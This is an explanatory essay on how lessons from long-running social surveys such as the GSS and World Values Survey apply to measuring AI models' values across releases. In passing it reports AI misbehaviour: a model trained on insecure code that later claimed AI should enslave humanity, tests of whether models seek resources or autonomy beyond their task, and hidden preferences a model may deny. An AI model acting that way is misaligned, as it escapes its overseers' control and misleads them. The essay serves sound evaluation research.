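# Lessons from longitudinal social surveys for tracking the values of AI systems over time

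## What a repeated survey of values measures, in people and in AI models

A longitudinal social survey asks a population the same questions at intervals, over years or decades, to see whether its attitudes and values have changed. Two of the best known are the General Social Survey (GSS), which has covered the United States since 1972, and the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981 and has since reached about 120 countries. Researchers now do something similar with AI language models by putting the same set of questions to successive versions of a model and comparing the answers. With both people and models, answers can change because the respondents have changed or because something about the questioning has, and researchers can't tell which from the raw figures alone.

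### The two surveys

The GSS began when the sociologist James A. Davis proposed a short questionnaire to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It covered 25 background characteristics, such as education and marital status, and nine attitudes, including happiness and trust in other people. Davis wanted to borrow the wording from earlier national surveys so that the first round would already show trends (Marsden, Smith and Hout, 2020, *Tracking US Social Change Over a Half-Century*). By 2004, the survey had grown to 4,624 variables in its combined data file, with answers from 45,803 people over 25 rounds (Smith, *Repeated cross-sectional research*).

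About half of the interview in those years was a "replicating core" of questions repeated regularly in the same words. A third of the core covers respondents' backgrounds, and the rest covers behaviour and attitudes on subjects such as abortion, capital punishment, government spending, religion and women's rights. Topical, cross-national and supplemental modules fill the other half. Both the core and the modules can include experiments with wording or question order. Since 1988 most questions have gone to only two-thirds of each round's respondents, which makes room for more questions but leaves fewer answers to each.

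NORC, the research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs the GSS, draws a new sample of American adults for every round. It ran the survey almost every year until 1993 and has run it every second year, with larger samples, since 1994. The first round surveyed 1,613 people. In 2024, according to NORC, 3,309 people completed the main questionnaire, a response rate of 44.6 percent.

Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan founded the World Values Survey, which grew out of the European Values Study. Its teams interview people in waves about five years apart. Seven waves ran between 1981 and 2022, and the eighth began in January 2024 and is planned to end in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*. The questions cover topics such as support for democracy, tolerance of foreigners and minorities, gender equality, religion, work and family. The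 survey required at least 1,000 respondents per country in its early waves and now generally requires 1,200 in countries of more than two million people. National teams translate an English master questionnaire into every language that at least 15 percent of the country speaks.

The further back a comparison goes, the fewer repeated questions it can use. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found 75 opinion questions common to waves five, six and seven of the WVS. Adding wave four cut the number to 48.

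An *item* is one survey question together with its answer options. The *instrument* is everything that produces the measurement: the items, their order, the instructions, the scoring, and the *mode*, meaning how people receive the questions, such as in a face-to-face interview or a web form. A *trend series* is the results from one item or scale at successive dates. Both the GSS and the WVS are mainly *repeated cross-sections*, which ask the same questions of a new sample each time, whereas a *panel* returns to the same people. The GSS had a panel component between 2006 and 2014 that re-interviewed people two and four years after their first interview, and Boukes, in *World Value Survey*, describes a Dutch panel within the WVS with interviews in 2012, 2020 and 2026.

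A survey's design affects what a trend can mean. In a repeated cross-section, the population's views can change even if no individual's do, because younger people replace older ones. A panel shows who changed their mind, though repeated questioning may affect the answers.

### What an observed change consists of

Survey researchers can break any difference between two rounds into three parts:

observed change = true change + change in measurement + sampling noise

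Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all adults agree with a statement in the first round of a survey and 52 percent agree in the second. Between rounds, the survey moves from interviews to a web form, which raises agreement by three percentage points. By chance, the first sample also comes out half a point too low and the second half a point too high.

| | First round | Second round | Change |
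|---|---|---|---|
| True share who agree | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Effect of the instrument | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Sampling noise | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Observed share | 49.5 | 55.5 | +6 |

The analyst sees only the bottom row. A six-point rise looks like a real movement of opinion, and two-thirds of it is not.

Analysts can calculate how large the noise is likely to be. With 1,500 respondents per round and simple random sampling, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/1500 + 0.25/1500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so in 19 cases out of 20 chance will contribute less than about 3.6 points in either direction. No such formula exists for the measurement term, and larger samples don't reduce it. With 15,000 respondents per round, the margin would shrink to about 1.1 points and the observed rise would be close to five points, so the analyst would report, with much more confidence, a change two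 and a half times the true one.

The terms can also offset each other. If true agreement had fallen by three points while the web form added three, the series would have stayed flat and nobody would have noticed the fall.

A constant error, however, does not distort a trend. If people had answered on the web in both rounds, the extra three points would have appeared in both and cancelled out in the difference. A survey can therefore track change with an imperfect question for fifty years, and improving the question can make new answers harder to compare with old ones. This is why NORC leaves the wording of old GSS questions alone. When the pandemic forced it to change the survey mode, it began asking users of the data to include a warning. The suggested text in NORC's *What's New in 2024* restates the identity in words: differences between the 2021, 2022 and 2024 rounds and earlier trends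 may reflect actual change, changed methods, or both.

Marsden and colleagues report that most of the social change in General Social Survey (GSS) data has been gradual. The real change between neighbouring rounds is therefore often small, and even a modest measurement effect can be larger.

The same identity holds for AI models, with a different source of noise. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so an unchanged model can give two answers to one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions in which repeated runs of the same version disagreed at rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent. Repeating the questions reduces this noise and costs little. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reports running fixed sets of questions on models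 from many companies for a few dollars per model or less, whereas the NSF expected to spend about $14 million on the 2026 and 2028 rounds of the GSS. Researchers can therefore make the noise term very small, but the measurement term remains and can be large. In Parikh's tests, adding "right?" to the end of a statement changed the rate at which models endorsed it by up to 32 points.

### Attitude questionnaires for models

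The most direct way to measure a model's values is to give it a questionnaire written for people. Liu and colleagues did this with 144 opinion questions from the seventh wave of the WVS. They asked the model to give a percentage for every option, rather than pick one, and compared these percentages with each country's survey results. The score is 1 when the two distributions match exactly, and it falls as the model assigns more of the total to options further from those people chose. GPT-5 matched the human answers most closely, with an average score of 0.86 across countries.

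The human percentages come from counting people who each chose one option, whereas the model writes out a whole distribution by itself. The similarity score is also a poor measure of change over time, because a model could move from one side of human opinion to the other and keep the same score. A trend series therefore needs the answers themselves.

What a survey of a model measures also depends on whose opinion the prompt requests. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four current models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how adults in a given country would answer on ten WVS indicators. This measures the model's picture of a country such as Norway or Egypt. If the next version answers differently about Norwegians, the most likely reason is that it has different information about them, and its own values may not have changed.

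### Choices between pairs of outcomes

A second approach uses paired choices instead of rating scales. The researcher asks the model which of two possible states of the world it would prefer, and repeats this over many pairs until the choices produce a ranking. The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment, which *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) cites as the foundation of its own questions to models. The best-known application to AI is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from the trivial ("You receive a kayak") to the important ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%").

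The researchers show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and tell it to reply with one letter. In most of their experiments, they ask each question ten times at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the replies are), then swap the outcomes and ask ten more times. The observed choice rate is the share of these 20 answers that favour outcome x.

Swapping the order of the options matters because models sometimes favour a letter. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model which always picks "A" is effectively indifferent. Averaging over both orders gives each option a choice rate of 50 percent in such cases, and the fitted rankings then predict choices much better.

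Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about 20 times each. The researchers start with a random selection, fit a provisional ranking, and then choose new pairs whose outcomes are close together in the ranking or have been compared only a few times. This takes far fewer queries, but later questions depend on earlier answers, so two versions of a model may be asked about different pairs. To build a trend series, researchers would have to use the same pairs each time or show that the selection doesn't affect the results.

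The last step turns choice rates into *utilities*, numbers that say how strongly the model prefers each outcome. In a Thurstonian model the utility of an outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The model chooses x over y whenever x's utility happens to be the higher of the two. The difference between two independent bell-curve quantities also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The probability that the difference is above zero is therefore

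P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Take a gap of 1 between the means and a variance of 0.5 for each outcome. The variances add up to 1, the square root of 1 is 1, and Φ(1) is 0.841, so x should win about 84 percent of the time. With variances of 2 the same gap gives Φ(0.5), or 69 percent. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce all the observed choice rates at once.

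Utilities enter this formula only as differences, and multiplying every μ and every σ by the same positive number changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit. A rise in an outcome's utility from 0.8 to 1.1 between two versions of a model is meaningless unless the researcher sets both the zero and the unit by the same rule each time.

Researchers usually check the fitted utilities by testing whether they predict choices between pairs held back from the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of held-back choices on average, and 88.9 percent in the worst case. So the method yields consistent rankings on current models, but what the rankings mean is in dispute.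 The same study found that promising a model its preferred outcomes did not improve its work.

Mazeika and colleagues then calculate *exchange rates* between goods, using outcomes that are quantities, such as the number of lives saved in a given country. For each good, they fit the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b, in which every doubling of the quantity N adds the same amount of utility. To find how many units of one good are worth a given amount of another, they set the two curves equal and solve for the quantity. If both goods have a = 1 and the first has a b that is higher by 2.3, one unit of the first equals e^2.3, or about ten units, of the second. In their most quoted result, GPT-4o's fitted utilities make one Japanese life worth about ten American ones. That ratio never appeared in the model's answers, which may include a denial of any such preference when someone asks directly.

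Exchange rates are hard to track over time because they grow exponentially with the utility gap. If the gap in the example rises from 2.3 to 3.0, the rate doubles from ten to twenty. Yet with variances of 0.5, the probability that the model chooses one unit of the preferred good over one unit of the other would rise only from 98.9 to 99.9 percent, a difference that 20 answers could not reveal. The fit also uses many other quantities, so it estimates the gap more precisely than one pair can, but a small change in the instrument could still produce a large apparent change in how a model values lives.

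### Free answers and a judge model

The remaining approach lets the model answer in its own words. Researchers have to sort these answers into categories before they can count them, so they usually use a *judge model*, an AI model that scores another model's answers.

In Kaplan's instrument, for example, one set of questions tests whether a model turns down chances to expand its own resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task requires. The set has 30 basic questions, each paraphrased six ways, for a total of 180 prompts. The model can seek the extra resource, decline it or hedge, and only declining counts as aligned. The 30 questions are treated as the independent units in the statistics, because paraphrases of the same question tend to draw similar answers.

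Free answers are closer to how people use these systems than a forced "A" or "B", but scoring them requires a second model as judge. A new judge, or a new rule on whether hedging counts as aligned, can change the score even when the tested model stays the same. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after, as other constant errors do. This argument fails when the judge cannot detect any of the change in the tested model. In Kaplan's data, most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

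### Releases and the case for tracking them

Successive rounds of a survey of models usually cover successive *releases*, which are published versions of a model with fixed weights (the numbers set by training). Researchers mostly reach commercial models over the internet by name, and some names are *aliases*, which a provider can redirect to another version. *Utility Engineering* lists some models by dated names that identify the version, such as claude-3.5-sonnet-20240620, and others by undated names, such as gpt-4o. An undated name may leave unclear which version gave the answers, and a later researcher who uses the same name may be questioning a different model.

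The reason to track values across releases is to catch harmful changes before they show up in use. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the risk from an AI system depends on its goals as well as its abilities, and that unintended goals can emerge. Training can also change goals by accident. Kaplan cites an experiment in which a model that learned to write insecure computer code later claimed that AI should enslave humanity. *The Moving Target* (2026), which followed four lines of open models through three generations each, concludes that trust scores should not be assumed to carry over from one generation to the next. Regular measurement might catch such changes early, but only if it can distinguish a change in the model from a change in the measurement. In Kaplan's example, a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9 percent. If the rise comes from the judge or from chance, people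 will search the training for a cause that does not exist, and may take the next alarm less seriously. It is worse if a change in the instrument cancels out a real shift in the model, because the new release then keeps the old one's good record.

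## Keeping the question fixed, and when that fails

The simplest protection against a false trend is to ask the same question in the same way every time. In *The Laws of Studying Societal Change*, Smith (2005) states this advice and its exceptions as two laws. The first is "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." The second is "When constant measures produce non-constant measurement, change the measure to measure change."

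The first law is meant to keep the measurement term of an observed change at zero. If the wording changes between two dates, the data can't separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of the later date. The second law covers cases in which the wording stays the same but its meaning, or the world it refers to, changes, so that repeating the question no longer measures the same thing.

### The first law at the GSS

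The General Social Survey's *Changes in Question Wording, Response Categories, and Format* opens with the policy to "exactly replicate questions over time", then lists eighteen pages of exceptions. Many look trivial, such as the use of "get" instead of the usual "obtain" in the gun permit question in 1974, 1975 and 1977. Other changes affected the results even though the question wording stayed the same. After 1987, the GSS dropped an instruction to interviewers about questions in which people rate groups such as liberals and Catholics on a temperature scale. In 1988 many more ratings were exactly 50 degrees, apparently because of this change.

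Smith, a long-serving principal investigator of the GSS, says the main bad reasons for changing a question are mistakes and the urge to improve it. In one international survey, one country's questionnaire lost the last item of a scale because someone copied the page from A4 onto shorter American paper. As an example of the urge to improve, pollsters asked Americans ten times between 1936 and 1972 whether they would vote for a woman as president, and used five different wordings.

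Errors can also enter after the interview. Researchers compared answers to an open question from Detroit surveys in 1955 and 1971 and found major shifts. The differences disappeared when the 1971 coders sorted the 1955 answers again.

The General Social Survey (GSS) publishes corrections for years after a round. According to its *Release Notes for GSS 1972-2024 Release 3a* (2026), 41 Spanish-speaking respondents received a wrong translation of a 2022 question, so the GSS voided their answers. In another question from that year, a coding error had removed the answer "You cannot rely on either of them" from the data, which affected 147 cases. Because the log is public, anyone who used the earlier files can check whether a result depended on these errors.

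### The missing "should"

In 1988 the GSS first asked whether people agreed that "Homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another." From 2006 to 2018 the questionnaire lacked the word "should", apparently by accident. Jeremy Freese, a principal investigator of the survey, noticed this in 2020, and the word returned in 2021. In earlier work, Rosenfeld had called the trend in responses the fastest change of attitude in US history, relying on GSS documentation that showed constant wording. *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (Rosenfeld, 2023) re-examined the trend.

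Without "should", the statement is partly about what the law is. In 2006, a supporter of same-sex marriage could disagree with it because few same-sex couples had the right to marry. After the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, an opponent could agree with it because all couples had that right. Both effects make the trend steeper, and agreement with the shortened statement rose quickly, by 2.68 percentage points a year.

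When the word "should" returned to the question, support appeared to fall, from 67.6 percent in 2018 to 64.4 percent in 2021. This may be due to the wording, or to the pandemic switch from face-to-face interviews to web and telephone in the same round. It may also be chance, since three points is within the margin of error for the difference between two simple random samples of 1,500 people. In 2022 support was 67.5 percent with the wording unchanged, so the result can move that much without a change in the question.

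The long-term estimate changed too. With the two wordings mixed together, Rosenfeld had put the rise at 1.88 points a year up to 2018. With the original wording alone, and the series extended to 2022, the figure is 1.67. The longer period, rather than the missing word, could explain the whole reduction. The total rise is almost the same in both calculations, at 56.4 and 55.7 points, but the second spreads it over 34 years instead of 30, and 56.4 divided by 34 is 1.66. The main finding holds with either figure, because the average for 504 GSS attitudes is only 0.34 points a year.

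Nobody can now find out how people interviewed between 2006 and 2018 would have answered the intended question. The General Social Survey (GSS) treats the two wordings as separate variables, and in 2024 it added a version that begins "Same-sex couples" instead of "Homosexual couples". In the GSS entry for *marsamey*, this version also lacks "should".

### When the same words measure something else

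Even if the GSS had left out "should" from the beginning, the 2015 ruling would have changed what agreeing meant. The second law is for problems like this.

Money is the simplest case. In the 1930s the Townsend plan proposed paying couples over 65 $200 a month, which was very generous then but would be meager now. If a poll kept that figure, its question would gradually come to describe a different policy. The GSS has to move its income brackets for the same reason. It raised the top one from "$25,000 or more" in 1972 to "$110,000 or more" in 2004.

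Words change meaning too. Gallup once asked which American city had the "gayest night life", meaning the liveliest, and in 1954 San Francisco came fifth. Until 1950, people took a question about whether the United States would fight "another war" to mean something like the Second World War. After the Korean War broke out, the meaning was no longer clear, and pollsters changed the phrase to "world war". A question's premise can also become false. The original GSS item on crime spending referred to halting "the rising crime rate", but by 2005 crime had not risen in most of the previous fifteen years.

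Smith regards such cases as uncommon, particularly if the survey uses standard terms and avoids slang. Of ten basic background questions on the GSS, six needed no change between 1972 and 2004. The advice for the other four is never simply to replace the old measure with a new one. The GSS usually asks both for a time so that it can calibrate one against the other.

A question also becomes less useful when nearly everyone agrees on the answer. If 97 percent of people accept a statement, the series can rise by only three more points, however much opinion changes after that. Smith reports that as support for integration grew, answers to many of the old GSS items on race became too lopsided to distinguish between people, so the GSS added new items and phased out the old ones.

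A scale can reach its ceiling well before the public is unanimous. The GSS measures views on abortion with six questions, written in 1965, about whether it should be legal in circumstances such as rape, poverty or danger to the woman's health. In *Updating A Time-Series of Survey Questions*, Cowan, Hout and Perrett (2021) point out that for over forty years, about 40 percent of Americans have had the top score. The scale can't show whether those people think alike. It also leaves out later disputes over access and insurance, so the researchers proposed a third law: "When the terms of debate change, change the questions to include new terms."

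Nine abortion experts with different political views wrote memos on what would matter in the next decade, and five survey specialists turned the memos into questions. The team tested 20 of these on a national panel to find ones that covered new subjects and distinguished among people who had agreed with all six old items. Nine were added to the 2018 GSS beside the old scale, without disturbing the long series. They cover topics such as whether the respondent would help a friend pay for an abortion, and they revealed more variety of opinion on both sides than the old scale had.

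### The dispute over rising prices

The best-known argument about the second law concerns Ronald Inglehart, the founder of the WVS. Inglehart's thesis was that rich countries were moving from materialist values, which put economic security and order first, to postmaterialist ones such as free expression and participation. Much of the evidence came from four items in the Euro-Barometer, a twice-yearly survey of western European countries. Respondents choose the most important and second most important goal for their country from these four:

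- maintaining order
- giving people more say in government decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

Respondents who pick order and prices count as materialists, those who pick the other two goals count as postmaterialists, and everyone else is "mixed". Nobody can therefore count as a materialist without picking prices. Critics argued that this became a serious flaw in the early 1980s, when inflation fell and unemployment rose across much of western Europe. People who worried about jobs rather than prices had no way to say so, and had to choose among the three remaining goals. The number of materialists would then fall even if people cared about economic security as much as ever.

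Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*, tested this in Canada in 1996, when inflation was 1.6 percent and unemployment 9.7 percent. A random half of about 1,400 people received the standard items by post. The other half received a version that replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs".

| Canada, 1996 | "Rising prices" version | "More jobs" version |
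|---|---|---|
| Chose the economic goal first | 15% | 52% |
| Materialist | 25% | 38% |
| Postmaterialist | 17% | 11% |

Experiments in Germany gave similar results. In 1997 the researchers asked the same Germans both versions about 15 minutes apart, and on average 34 percent changed type from one version to the other. Replacing one option also changed how many people chose the others. Among western Germans who saw the jobs version first, 28 percent gave priority to order. In the second version, which didn't have the jobs option, 44 percent of the same people did.

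Clarke and colleagues conclude that much of the shift recorded since the early 1980s is an artefact. Inglehart and Abramson (1999) reply in *Measuring Postmaterialism* that inflation does influence the answers, but a substantial shift remains after controlling for it. They add that rising unemployment partly offset the effect of falling inflation, whereas the critics' account implies that rising unemployment should have pushed the index up. In *A Refined Inglehart Index Of Materialism And Postmaterialism*, Hansen and Tol corrected the national averages for inflation and violent crime and also found a remaining trend, which economic growth alone could not explain.

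The two sides have evidence about different quantities. The experiments show that the choice of options strongly affects how many materialists a survey finds on a given date, but they can't show how much of a twenty-year trend comes from this, because that would require asking both versions at the beginning and the end. The statistical corrections cover the whole period, but they only estimate how people would have answered if prices had behaved differently. It seems most likely that values did shift, but by less than the raw series shows. A second version of the items, asked regularly from the late 1970s, would have given a firmer answer.

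### What to freeze for a language model

In one respect the first law is easier to follow with models. There are no interviewers to train, and a program can send exactly the same characters every time. But the characters that matter include more than the question. A researcher who wants to repeat a measurement on next year's release needs to keep:

- the item, down to its punctuation
- the answer options, their labels and order, and the form in which the model has to reply
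- the order of the items, and whether the model can see its earlier answers
- the system prompt, meaning the instructions that precede the user's message
- each translation, as a version of its own
- the scoring rules, including any instructions to a judge model, and the raw answers

The raw answers should be archived, for the reason the Detroit coders discovered. If a new judge model replaces the old one, it can score the old answers again, and any difference between the old and new results that then disappears came from the change of judge. The archive should also record the exact model release and its settings, because these can change a result even when the wording stays the same.

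Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, come close to this standard. They gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They published their exact prompts and logged the model version, time and settings for every answer. They sent each statement in a separate request with no conversation history, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

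Their results also show why a translation needs to count as part of the instrument. The models included three generations from OpenAI, and these are the generations' economic scores, with lower numbers further to the left:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −5.65 | −5.68 | −5.71 |
| French | −0.87 | −6.62 | −7.43 |

A researcher who tracked these models in English would report no change, while one who tracked them in French would report a move of more than six points to the left, almost all of it between the first two models. The official French wording can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 also scored far to the right of its English position on an independent French translation. The effect of using French varied between generations, so it does not cancel out of the trend. Researchers therefore need a separate series for each language, and can't fill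 a gap in one with a figure from another.

The instructions surrounding a question can also affect the results. With neutral instructions, the scores of Qwen-2.5, a Chinese model, did not differ reliably between languages. When the researchers assigned it five political identities from Argentina, reliable differences appeared under four of them.

### How far a paraphrase moves a model

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the wording while keeping the intended meaning. They machine-translated the questionnaire into German and back, which altered 53 of the 62 English statements, 57 of the Spanish and 59 of the French. All five models then answered the new versions four times.

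The models' overall placements moved when the statements were reworded, even though their answers to individual items look stable. The correlation between a model's average answers to the original and reworded statements ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. With all models pooled, it was 0.920 in English, 0.927 in Spanish and 0.944 in French. But in English, four of the five models shifted to the right on the economic axis, by between 0.906 and 2.469 points. Under the original wording, all five had scored between −4.87 and −6.28, so the largest shift exceeded the 1.4-point gap between the most and least left-wing models.

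Scores can shift a lot even when the old and new answers are highly correlated, because a movement shared by all the answers doesn't affect the correlation. If every answer moved one step towards "agree", the correlation would be 1. But the economic score adds up weighted answers to 18 statements and divides the total by 8, so small movements in one direction accumulate. A two-point shift requires a change of 16 in the total, which averages less than one unit per statement. A researcher who checks a revised questionnaire only by its correlation with the old one could therefore miss the kind of error that creates a false trend.

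The researchers don't attribute these shifts entirely to wording, because they collected answers to the two versions in separate sessions. Four repetitions also leave some noise, and translating the statements into German and back may have changed what some of them mean, much as dropping "should" did at the GSS. Sensitivity also varies between models. GPT-3.5 had the lowest correlations, between 0.79 and 0.82, while those of GPT-5.2 were all about 0.95 or higher. Comparing one release's answers to the old wording with the next release's answers to a new wording is still unreliable, because a difference of a point or two could come entirely from the questionnaire.

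Researchers can rely less on any single phrasing by keeping several fixed. Kaplan's instrument, for example, has six paraphrases of every basic question. The spread in answers across the paraphrases gives an idea of how much the wording matters, provided the set stays the same from release to release.

### When to retire an item

Items with fixed wording become dated for models too, though slightly differently. People answer the Euro-Barometer items in light of the economy at the time, while a model draws on its training text and the prompt. A release trained on more recent text may have learned higher prices, so its choice between $3,000 and a car could change even if it values money and cars as before. Likewise, a 10 percent fall in global poverty will represent a different number of people as the starting level changes. Following the second law, researchers could state the year and the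 baseline in such items, or write a new version and run it beside the old one.

An item has reached a ceiling when every new release answers it identically. It then adds the same amount to every score, so it can't contribute to a trend. But a small number of answers can make agreement look more complete than it is. If a model gives the same answer 20 times out of 20, its true rate of other answers could still be as high as 14 percent (the 95 percent upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20)). It takes about 300 identical answers to bring that limit down to 1 percent. The agreement should also hold when the item is reworded, since it may depend on one phrasing. If the item has been published, it may have been in the models' training data, in which case a new item on the same subject might still get different answers.

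Whether to drop an item that passes these checks depends on its purpose. Researchers tracking gradual change need items on which releases still differ, so they can drop one that several successive releases from different developers have answered alike. Near-unanimity is normal for an item meant to warn of rare misaligned answers, so it isn't a reason to drop one. In Kaplan's example, the worrying change was a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4 to 0.9 percent, which researchers would miss if they had dropped the item because 99.6 percent of answers were harmless. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise that small requires about 4,000 independent answers from each release.

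Human surveys have to drop exhausted items because interview time is limited. Asking a model a question costs very little, so researchers can take an item out of the trend score and keep asking it. They then have to recalculate the scores of earlier releases from the remaining items, which they can do only if they saved the answers to each item separately.

New items should follow the abortion example and distinguish between respondents who share the top score. If every release now declines access that its task doesn't require, a harder item could describe a case in which the extra access would clearly help the user. Models may disagree on it because they weigh the considerations differently or because the question is ambiguous, so researchers have to pilot the item to find out which before adding it to the series.

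## Running the old and new versions side by side

When researchers have to change a question, they can ask the old and new versions at the same time and measure the difference in answers. If that difference is stable, they can use it to join the old series to the new one.

### The split-ballot test

A *split-ballot test* gives different versions of an instrument to random parts of one sample. The GSS has split its respondents into random halves since 1973, so it can give one half the standard wording and the other half a variant. Because the split is random, the halves should be alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from chance differences. Both halves also answer during the same months, so events in the news can't explain a gap between their answers.

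The *form effect* is the difference between the two results. If a share pX agrees on form X and a share pY on form Y,

form effect = pY − pX

standard error = √(pX(1 − pX)/nX + pY(1 − pY)/nY)

where nX and nY are the numbers of people who answered each form. With 1,500 respondents in halves of 750, and agreement near 50 percent, the standard error is √(0.25/750 + 0.25/750), or about 2.6 percentage points. Two identical forms would then differ by up to 5 points in 19 tests out of 20. A real form effect has to be about 7 points for a test of this size to detect it four times out of five. Most surveys do somewhat worse than this, because they cluster their interviews in selected areas and give some respondents more weight than others. Statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the *design effect*.

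For trends, the size of the form effect matters less than whether it stays the same, since a constant error cancels out. Researchers can check this by repeating the whole test at a later date:

change in form effect = (pY − pX at the second date) − (pY − pX at the first date)

The change in the form effect equals the difference between the trends measured with the two forms. Estimating it takes four samples, so with 750 people in each the standard error rises to √(4 × 0.25/750), or 3.7 percentage points. A pair of ordinary split-ballot tests can therefore miss a change of several points in the form effect.

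### Two experiments, eight years apart

The GSS ran such a pair in 1974 and 1982, and Schuman and Scott (1988) compared the results in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*. On one form, people agreed or disagreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. The other form also offered the answers that the sexes are equally suited and that women are better suited.

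| Said men are better suited | 1974 | 1982 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 47.0% | 37.7% | −9.3 |
| Choice of three answers | 33.1% | 24.4% | −8.7 |
| Form effect | −13.9 | −13.3 | +0.6 |

A survey that used the same form at both dates would have shown a fall of about nine points, whichever form it used. Switching from the first form to the second would have shown a fall of almost 23 points, and switching from the second to the first would have shown a rise of nearly five. The two forms' trends differ by 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the result is consistent with a constant form effect but doesn't prove one. The true difference could be as much as seven points.

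The question in the other experiment was whether local courts deal too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. One form of the question added a filter: "or don't you think you have enough information about the courts to say?"

| | Standard, 1974 | Standard, 1982 | Filtered, 1974 | Filtered, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not harshly enough | 77.9% | 86.2% | 60.3% | 76.3% |
| Too harshly, or about right | 15.3% | 10.1% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
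| Don't know | 6.8% | 3.8% | 29.0% | 14.4% |

Schuman and Scott found no significant change in this form effect over time, but the result depends on the scale. In percentage points, the filter's effect on "don't know" halved, from 22.2 to 10.6, and the share who wanted harsher courts rose by 8 points on the standard form and 16 on the filtered one. Their test evidently compares odds, the share who said "don't know" divided by the share who gave an opinion. The filter multiplied these odds by 5.6 in 1974 and by 4.3 in 1982, and chance could explain the difference. Among people who gave an opinion, the forms nearly agree, with support for harsher treatment rising from 84 to 90 percent on the standard form and from 85 to 89 percent on the filtered one.

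This matters when converting results from one form to the other. An analyst who subtracted the 22-point difference measured in 1974 from the filtered result for 1982 would estimate that minus 8 percent of Americans had no opinion.

An average form effect can also hide differences between groups. In 1982 the form effect on the item about men and politics was 22 points among people with less than twelve years of schooling and 4 points among those with more than twelve. Schuman and Scott (1989) warn in *Response Effects Over Time* that the two forms therefore lead to different conclusions about education. If a country becomes better educated, the average form effect will shrink even if the effect within each education group stays the same.

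Random assignment can go wrong. The General Social Survey's *Experimental Forms* reports a fault in the procedure in 1978, 1980 and 1982–1985, a period that includes the second round of these experiments. It tells users to apply corrective weights.

### Large and small wording effects

The best-known split ballot on the GSS concerns government spending. Interviewers ask half the respondents whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on "welfare", and ask the other half about "assistance to the poor". Far more people say "too little" to the second version. Smith explains that the wording experiments on the spending items began in 1984 as part of a general reform of the list. The GSS then kept both versions in all 22 rounds up to 2018. Splitting the sample makes the standard error for each version about 40 percent larger, but researchers can see the effect of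 the wording in every round and never have to join one series to the other.

More often, survey designers hope to find no form effect so that they can adopt the new wording. *An Experiment on Gender-Neutral Wording Changes for the Free Expression Items* (Morgan, 2024) reports such a test. The GSS asks whether people with unpopular views should be allowed to give a speech, teach in a college or have their book in the public library. The old form referred to "a man who admits he is a Communist" and called him "he", while the new form used "a self-identified Communist" and "this person". Six kinds of people and three kinds of expression gave 18 comparisons in 2021, and the GSS repeated 12 of them in 2022.

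The new wording changed the share of tolerant answers by between −3.9 and +3.4 points in 2021 and between −6.3 and +2.1 points in 2022, with no consistent pattern. In 2021, the share of respondents who would allow the person to speak was 3.4 points higher for "a gay person" than for "a man who admits that he is homosexual". The confidence interval excluded zero, but that should happen by chance in about one of 18 comparisons. The GSS dropped the items on gay people before 2022, so nobody could check whether the effect would recur.

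Morgan concludes that the gender-neutral wording should become standard in 2026 unless the 2024 results are surprising. The case is good, but the tests were not very sensitive. Standard errors in 2022 reached 3.9 points, whereas the simple formula, which ignores weighting and sample design, gives at most 2.1 for halves of about 1,130 people. Tolerance on these items rose by at most 0.8 points a year between 2008 and 2018, so an undetected wording effect of three points would equal almost four years of the fastest change. Anyone studying a short trend across the wording change should still allow for such an effect.

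### From an overlap to a splice

An *overlap period* is a time when a survey uses both the old and the new instrument. To *splice* two series is to join them with a correction estimated from the overlap. In the simplest splice, the analyst subtracts the old instrument's result in the overlap period from the new instrument's result and adds the difference to every earlier figure.

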